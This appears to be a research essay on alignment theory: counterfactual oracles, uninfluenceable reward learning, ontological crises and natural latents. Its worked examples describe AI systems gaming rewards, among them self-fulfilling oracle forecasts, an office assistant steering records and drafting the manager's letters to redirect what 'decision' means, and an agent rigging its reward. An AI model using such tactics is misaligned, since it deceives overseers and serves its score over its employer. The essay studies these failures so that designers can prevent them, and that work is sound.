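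Armstrong replied that he meant X for events that could have turned out differently, such as a button press. He did not intend it for an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy and has to work out whether the copy's move would change along with its own. Soares's objection therefore limits where designers can use the method, but it doesn't undermine the shutdown example.

### An answer that nobody reads

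The counterfactual oracle is the best-developed design of this kind. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a random event H occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If H doesn't happen, the operators give the oracle a reward of 0, shut it down, and only then read its answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_H a variable that is 1 if H happens and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

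−I_H(F − o)².

The expected reward is highest when the answer o equals E[F | H], the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a twin network, a diagram with one copy of the world where people read the answer and a second where nobody does. Only the second copy has an arrow into the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

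An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would predict 10.5 for this company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to make this self-fulfilling prediction, but its answer of 6 is less useful to investors. *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask such oracles, acknowledges that the answer is about a world we don't live in.

The method fails if the oracle's influence reaches the cases it learns from. Suppose an answer is hidden, so the staff ask a second oracle the same question and publish its forecast of 6. The company then makes 7.8, and the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask again after an answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators are likely to repeat their questions anyway, perhaps in different words.

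Rubi and Johannes also consider two developers whose oracles answer the same question. Each oracle learns only from cases in which its own answer is hidden, but the public can usually still read the other's. If investors react to either forecast in the way just described, the answers o₁ and o₂ must satisfy

o₁ = 4.2 + 0.6o₂ and o₂ = 4.2 + 0.6o₁,

which makes both of them 10.5. This is the self-fulfilling forecast again, although neither oracle has ever learned from a case in which people read its own answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that the developers could prevent this by using the same random numbers, so that both answers are hidden together.

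Another option is to ask what would happen if no oracle existed. Rubi and Johannes find this hard to define, because much existing software makes predictions and even people can make self-fulfilling ones. It is also unclear how to train such an oracle, since nobody can pick some of the questions at random and resolve them in a world without oracles.

### What "read" refers to

When a machine actually hides the answer and measures the profit, the designers don't need a latent for "nobody read the answer", and leaks are physical faults that engineers can look for. But hiding answers is slow and expensive, so designers might instead ask a learned world model what the profit would have been if nobody had read the answer. They would then need a naming rule to pick out "read" among the model's latents.

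Suppose a mailing list automatically sends every forecast to investors, and in all the records somebody also opened the answer file. The records then fit two meanings of "read" equally well: "somebody opened the file" and "investors know the forecast". If "read" means opening the file, then in the counterfactual the file stays closed but the emails still go out.

The oracle can gain from this. Suppose the company's profit without a published forecast averages 6, with a variance of 4. If "read" means that investors know the forecast, the best answer is 6 and its expected score is −4. If it means that somebody opened the file, the best answer is 10.5. Publication multiplies the random part of the profit by 0.7, which reduces the variance to 0.49 × 4 = 1.96, so the expected score is −1.96. Under the original naming, an answer of 10.5 would have scored −4 − 4.5² = −24.25. The decomposition used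 for the office assistant gives

−1.96 − (−4) = −20.25 + 22.29.

The oracle loses 20.25 by giving a worse answer to the original question and gains 22.29 from the redrawing. The mailing list is an invented example, but Rubi and Johannes make the related point that training may favour a less accurate model of the counterfactual world if that world is easier to predict, because nobody can check a counterfactual outcome from outside.

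Even when an oracle is trained on answers that were really hidden, its behavior may depend on which variable counts as the label. The post on online supervised learning originally argued that an oracle couldn't cheat if a secure program simply compared its answer with a label. Its author changed position in the comments, because a trained system whose goal is to bring its answer close to the label could try to change the label. How it would do that depends on what "training label" means in the system's own objective. For a profit forecast, the label could be the profit itself, the published figure or a number in the computer's memory, and all three normally agree during training.

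### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An oracle's reward function is fixed, whereas other agents have to learn theirs. Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process ρ by the probability P(R | h, ρ) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The average reward function after that history is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R.

Let ξ be the agent's prior, meaning the probability it initially gives to each possible environment. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h′, the sum

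Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π.

Uninfluenceability requires a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where μ stands for a possible environment. The agent can find out which environment it is in, and so which reward function applies, but it can't change either.

The example of the child choosing between banking and medicine shows the difference. Suppose the child asks one parent and adopts the answer. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, so there are four equally likely environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. Whichever parent the child asks, the average reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2, so the process is unriggable.

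To be uninfluenceable, the process would also need a suitable rule η. If the mother says "banker", the environment is BB or BD and the child is certain that R_B applies, so η must assign R_B to BD. But if the father says "doctor", the environment is BD or DD and the child is certain that R_D applies, so η must assign R_D to BD. No rule can do both. If the parents always agree, however, only BB and DD are possible, and the process is uninfluenceable.

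### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one itself and put it in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, writing a new one gains it nothing.

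This is a counterfactual reward function, the one that people would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy π. For each environment, the agent works out which histories π would have produced and what the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

In the paper's grid world, the agent walks to the mother under the fixed policy, so the correct reward function is the one she would name. When the parents' answers are independent, an ordinary agent asks the father, who is closer, and expects an average reward of 5.2. It earns only 2.45 under the reward function the mother would have named, because the parents disagree half the time. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and earns 5.0. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9, so it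 has no reason to avoid the question as the ordinary agent did.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks. It gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 point each time it asks for ID and each time a human check, made on a random 1% of people, finds a mistake. Half the people are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two thirds of the time. Judging by appearance earns about 0.50 points per person, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99.

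The designers can replace "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for ID". Only adults meet this condition, so the robot can no longer make more people eligible for a drink by handing out extra wristbands. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The result depends on the choice of safe policy. If the grid world's designers had chosen a policy that walked to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. People also lose some control over the agent, because a real correction may not count unless they would have made it under the safe policy too. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore don't recommend this method if people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world.

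The method can fix the office assistant's naming rule, though this application is an inference. Suppose the employer chooses the latent for "decision" using the records that would have existed if the assistant had processed all orders in their usual sequence, rather than the actual records. Those records lack the extra stationery orders, so the manager's judgement, J, still matches more labels than the submitted form, C. J therefore keeps the name, and the assistant no longer gains by steering the records.

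This works only if the world model correctly predicts what the clerk would have recorded. "The clerk's record" is now a term in a counterfactual query, so it needs a naming rule of its own. If the employer replaced it with "what the user wants", the agent would have even more room to redraw the variable. The phrase could refer to what the manager says, what she signs or what she would conclude on reflection. All of these would exist under the safe policy, so specifying that policy doesn't determine which one counts.

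### What the proof takes as fixed

Armstrong and colleagues prove their results for a given set of environments and reward functions. Each reward function assigns a number to every complete history, and terms such as "the mother's answer" only describe parts of this mathematical model. The theorems therefore don't cover a learned model in which "the mother's answer" comes to refer to something else. This limit is an inference from the definitions. Armstrong and colleagues say only that terms such as "parent" would need defining.

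The grid world shows how an agent could exploit this. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, but the child can ask only one parent in each episode. A world model with separate latents for the two answers fits the data no better than a model with a single latent for "what my parents think". If "the mother's answer" refers to this shared latent, the counterfactual agent can ask the father and expect 5.2. Using the rewards from the experiments,

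5.2 − 5.0 = (2.45 − 5.0) + (5.2 − 2.45) = −2.55 + 2.75.

The agent gains 0.2 by its own measure while losing more than half of its correct reward. Within each model, the counterfactual learning process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, explains why the data can't distinguish the two models. In his example, an agent chooses one of two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. In one environment the outcomes of the two actions are independent, but in another a single hidden fact determines both. An agent that acts once can't tell which environment it is in. Two agents could find out by taking different actions under the same hidden conditions and comparing their results, but the child has no second agent.

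Dividing one variable into two can also weaken the guarantee. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions and the same best policy, if the set of environments is large enough. This holds even for the chess game where the agent can reverse its reward before the coin toss.

The construction in the proof replaces the chess game's coin toss with two independent hidden facts, namely how the coin would land if the agent reversed its reward and how it would land if it didn't. The new process is uninfluenceable, but the best policy is still to reverse the reward and lose on purpose. Designers would therefore have to check that the environments describe one coin rather than two before relying on the guarantee.

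A change in the model can leave even a carefully defined event ambiguous. Armstrong and O'Rourke represent an event by a function that gives its probability after each complete history. They note that events that are indistinguishable in the model share the same function. In their concert model, "the robot hands over a drink" and "the customer gets a drink" therefore count as the same event. If a later model includes customers who refuse the drink, the two events differ, and the old function doesn't determine which one the designers meant.

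A sealed record avoids some of these problems. If the employer stored the 200 original labels before the assistant started work, later orders couldn't affect them, and nobody would have to predict what the clerk would have written. But retraining could still change the latents that the naming rule compares with those labels. If the retrained model's version of J matched only 193 of them while C still matched 194, "decision" would refer to the form, even though the labels hadn't changed.

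## Latents that translate between world models

The naming rule compares latents with labels, so sealing the labels does not protect it if retraining can replace the latents. A possible fix is to state counterfactual queries only over variables that any good model of the same data must contain in some form. Retraining could change how the model encodes such a variable, but any good model would still contain it.

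### A goal from an old model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. In one example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. Like Soares's diamond-producing system, the agent can no longer apply its goal once it adopts a new model, here a quantum one that may contain no atoms. Defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs would avoid this, but de Blanc objects that inputs are only a proxy for what people want and that the agent may manipulate them.

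His method builds a map φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state x the value U(φ(x)), where U is the old utility function. If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent averages U over them. A computer searches for φ and a second map in the other direction that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. In one example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best maps found in ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones, so the agent still goes to the right end.

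The map depends on how the models behave, not on how their states are numbered. It would therefore undo the swapped numbers in the open-door example, provided the agent's actions or observations distinguish an open door from a closed one.

A new state is harder to translate when it has no clear counterpart in the old model. Suppose the office assistant's old model had only the states "approved" and "rejected", and its new model separates the manager's judgement, J, from the submitted form, C. If φ split "she dislikes the plan but the form goes through" equally between the old states, the assistant would earn 10 points by staying silent for each of the 10 plans she likes and 5 for each of the 80 in-between cases, or 500 in total. That total is wrong whether the employer meant J or C. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models.

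### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latents are certain to have a translation, instead of building a map for each pair of models. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned models of the same data, divided into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the data the same probabilities but may use different latents. Each agent's latents fully explain the connection between the parts, so anyone who knows them learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's latents, whichever ones he uses.

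A natural latent is one that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ)P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent over two separate chunks of gas in equilibrium. Either chunk gives a precise estimate of it, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one chunk gives you almost no further information about the motion in the other. This suggests, in answer to de Blanc, that a goal about temperature can carry over to a new model of physics if that model makes the same predictions about both chunks and explains what connects them.

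Suppose a manager approves half of all plans, and writes a letter and has a conversation about each one. Both always reveal her decision. The letter is also long or short, and the conversation warm or brisk, independently and at random. The letter and the conversation are both favourable half the time, but if they were unrelated, this would happen only a quarter of the time. Once her decision is known, the letter's length doesn't help predict the conversation's tone. Her decision therefore meets both conditions.

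Alice's model has a latent for the decision. Bob's has a latent for mood, with four values: for and warm, for and brisk, against and warm, against and brisk. His latent also makes the letter and conversation independent, and merging the two "for" moods and the two "against" moods gives Alice's latent. Bob's latent can't be recovered from Alice's, because the decision doesn't reveal the tone.

### Why the translation must exist

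Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The reason is easy to see for a yes-or-no decision. Take any value b of Bob's latent, and let p be the probability of a favourable letter given b. The conversation always agrees with the letter, so it is also favourable with probability p. But given b the two are independent, so they disagree with probability

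p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

They never disagree, so p must be 0 or 1. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one decision.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use the entire letter as his latent, since anyone who knows the letter learns nothing more about it from the conversation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of the letter. Bob could also use the entire conversation, so her latent must be a function of that too.

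If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each person's latent determines the other's. The labels can still differ, with 1 meaning approval in one model and rejection in the other. Engineers can match the labels by checking which value goes with favourable letters.

In a real office, the letter and conversation would share more than her decision, such as her reasons. Her decision would then fail mediation, because the reasons would still connect the letter and the conversation. By the theorem, however, redundancy alone ensures that Bob's model determines her decision. She does lose uniqueness, because "her decision", "her reasons" and the two combined can all be recovered from either part, so a naming rule would have to choose among them.

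### How much error the theorem tolerates

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require certain combinations never to occur, such as a favourable letter followed by an unfavourable conversation. The theorem therefore has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. Write H(Λ | X) for the uncertainty that remains about Λ once X is known. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already certain. If ε_red is at least the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing either part, and ε_med is the information that the parts still share once Bob's latent is known, then

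H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Suppose the conversation gives the wrong impression in 1% of cases, at random. There is originally 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. About 0.08 bits remain after the conversation, and none after the letter. If Bob's latents explain the connection perfectly, they leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the decision.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that low uncertainty may or may not imply that a translation is usually right, but in this example it does. Given a value of Bob's latent, let p and q be the probabilities that the letter and the conversation are favourable. The letter and conversation disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is never less than the smaller of p and 1 − p. That smaller number is the probability that the best guess about the decision is wrong. Since the letter and conversation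 disagree only 1% of the time, Bob's latent gives the right decision at least 99% of the time.

In a larger example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches usually give the same result, unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping the data, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500.

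Some latents are too detailed to recover from either part but contain something coarser that can be recovered. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, either one reveals whether the room is above or below that point. The post was meant to prove that whenever a latent like the room's temperature exists, an approximately recoverable one does too. One step of the August 2025 proof was invalid, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported in January 2026 that the error in one such step had no upper limit. A new proof followed in August 2026. Engineers who find a latent like the room's temperature can therefore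 expect it to have a coarser version that each part nearly determines.

### The manager's judgement and her form

Suppose a conversation always reveals J, the form always reveals C, and J and C disagree on 1% of plans on ordinary days, when the assistant sends its messages. If she approves half the plans, J and C are each natural over the conversation and the form to within about 0.08 bits. The theorem correctly implies that J and C nearly determine each other.

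On silent days the results for 100 plans are different:

| | Form approves | Form rejects |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the plan | 10 | 0 |
| She dislikes the plan | 80 | 10 |

Looking at the pre-ticked form reduces the uncertainty about her judgement, J, only from 0.47 bits to 0.45, so J fails redundancy. C fails it too, because a conversation about her judgement gives almost no information about the form. The only latent that passes is a constant, which anyone can recover from anything. It also satisfies mediation to within 0.016 bits, since the conversation and the form share almost no information on silent days.

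J and C can each qualify as natural latents if the employer looks at other pairs of records. J is natural over a letter and a conversation in which she gives her considered view, and C is natural over the form and the payment record. Any model that predicts all four records well and explains the connections within each pair must therefore contain both latents. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The employer therefore chooses a pair of records instead of a latent, which is easier to explain and check.

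Ordinary records would not test that choice, because J and C nearly coincide in them. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* suggests a better test. It proves that if a latent stays approximately natural over a mixture of data sources as their proportions change, it is approximately natural over each source. The employer could mix cases from ordinary and silent days in different proportions. When 1% of cases come from silent days, the conversation and form disagree on about 1.8% of plans, which still looks like noise. When half the cases do, the conversation and form disagree on about 40%. The letter and conversation agree at any proportion.

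Such data would also make the old naming rule, which counts matching labels, harder to steer. Suppose the employer adds 100 silent-day cases and labels each with the manager's considered view. J's lead over C grows from 2 labels to 82. Each batch of 20 stationery orders narrows the gap by 5 and loses the assistant 50 points, so it would need 17 batches to put C ahead and would lose 850 points. Even with "decision" meaning C, it would end up with 900 − 850 = 50 points, less than the 100 it earns from business as usual.

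### Equal information, different effects

In the weapons game, two latents can translate perfectly into each other and still give different answers to a counterfactual query. Let X₁ be what a player says about the weapons and X₂ be how she fights. Her ranking and her knowledge always change together, so you can infer from either one whether she has faced a mace, and each is a natural latent. They are interchangeable under the theorem, but restoring her original ranking lowers her predicted spending only if her purchases depend on her ranking and not on her knowledge.

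The theorem compares the probabilities that models assign to the data, whereas the score depends on what happens under an intervention. If the designers stated the query over the shared fact instead, they would get the same result as Holtman's treatment of both variables, without knowing in advance that knowledge is a separate variable. But they could no longer ask about the ranking alone, which was their original question.

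A guaranteed translation may also be hard to find. If Bob uses the whole letter as his latent, Alice's latent is a function of it, but computing that function requires reading the letter. The theorem sets no limit on how complicated the function may be. A flexible enough search can also find functions that fit the data for the wrong reasons, as happened with non-linear maps in neural networks. If engineers learn the function from labels, the assistant can steer those labels as before. Even if they find the right function, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score uses it, so a program that computes "decision" from C will keep doing so however easy J is to recover.

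### Small disagreements and a changed office

The result also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that it can fail badly when their predictions are only nearly the same. In its example, a channel receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

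Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. That is the amount of evidence it would take to change either one's mind. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. With larger numbers, the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the gap between the predictions.

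The post considers using a different measure of closeness, or assuming one true distribution that both agents try to learn. It also constructs a different kind of latent by resampling each part of the data given the others. In the channel example, these latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the data. A later addition proves a general bound for such latents, but the bound weakens as the number of variables increases.

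Readers disagreed about whether the example reveals a flaw. One pointed out that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change the latents. Another replied that alignment requires people to specify which concept they mean. A third doubted that agents with slightly different training data would differ as Alice and Bob do, and thought a realistic agent would keep both theories, with a separate latent for each. Another suggestion was that a measure of closeness should account for interventions, which is necessary for the weapons game.

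An agent that acts can cause such a change as well as learn about it. Suppose that, under the employer's rule, "decision" refers to whichever latent is natural over the manager's letters and at least one other kind of record. At first this is J, which her letters share with her conversations. The assistant then offers to draft her letters. Each draft repeats whatever the form says, and the assistant sends it automatically unless she edits it, which she rarely does. Her letters now agree with the forms instead of the conversations, so on silent days the rule selects C. The score for 100 plans rises from 100 to 900, minus whatever the assistant gives up to introduce the drafts.

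Her judgement of the plans hasn't changed, so the gain comes from redrawing. C is a natural latent in the new office, so it would pass a check of the two conditions. The employer could prevent the gain by applying the rule only to records from before the drafts, but the rule would then also exclude legitimate changes in how she communicates.

### Rewards defined by an experiment

Designers can avoid translating latents if they define the reward through observable consequences. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a state of the world as the probabilities of what the agent would observe after each possible sequence of actions. Any model that predicts observations can express such a state, whatever its latents are. The essay proves that every suitable reward function over these states corresponds to an experiment whose estimate of the reward is correct on average.

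For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it has to weigh some before it can tell how much reward it is earning. The employer could similarly define "the manager's decision" as her answer after somebody shows her the plan with neither box ticked, and retraining would not change which experiment this is.

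The experiment can interfere with the task. In another of the essay's examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at the paperclips ruins them. Similarly, the query is about the manager's silence, and asking her about every plan would end it. The method also doesn't prevent direct tampering, since the assistant could influence her before the experiment.

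This kind of reward also excludes some counterfactual queries. For example, it must be the same for both models of the lamp with a hidden coin toss, because no experiment can distinguish them. It can therefore cover queries about what usually happens on silent days, but perhaps not about what would have happened to one particular plan.

### Do good models share our concepts?

Natural latents are useful for naming only if they exist for the things people care about. Wentworth and Lorell offer some indirect evidence that they do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. They also cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Since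 a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between two parts of the data, a system with limited capacity has a reason to represent it.

Another explanation is that current networks learn from much the same material. People took the photographs and wrote the text, mostly recording objects and events at human scale. Cameras capture the light that human eyes can see. Two networks trained on such data may both learn the concept of a car because people photograph and discuss cars. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about what a network trained only on quantum simulations or maps of distant galaxies would learn.

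Even if networks trained on all these kinds of data together ended up with the same concepts, the data would still come from instruments that people designed, guided by their theories of what was worth measuring. Concepts from different scales may also fail to combine into one scheme. Rays describe light well at large scales, but that description breaks down near the bright lines where rays focus, and physicists need concepts there that neither rays nor waves supply on their own.

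Even temperature depends on how an observer divides up the gas. Each chunk must contain enough molecules to give a precise estimate, and the chunks must be far enough apart to be nearly independent. The theorem still applies once two agents agree on the parts and the predictions, but this dependence affects how often designers can expect those conditions to hold.

The less ambitious explanation may be enough for a term such as "the manager's decision". Decisions are a human-scale concept, and a model trained on what people write about them is likely to represent them much as people do. If so, that agreement depends on the training data and can weaken when the data change. An assistant that drafts the manager's letters and is later trained on them supplies part of its own training data, and in those letters her judgement and her form may no longer differ.
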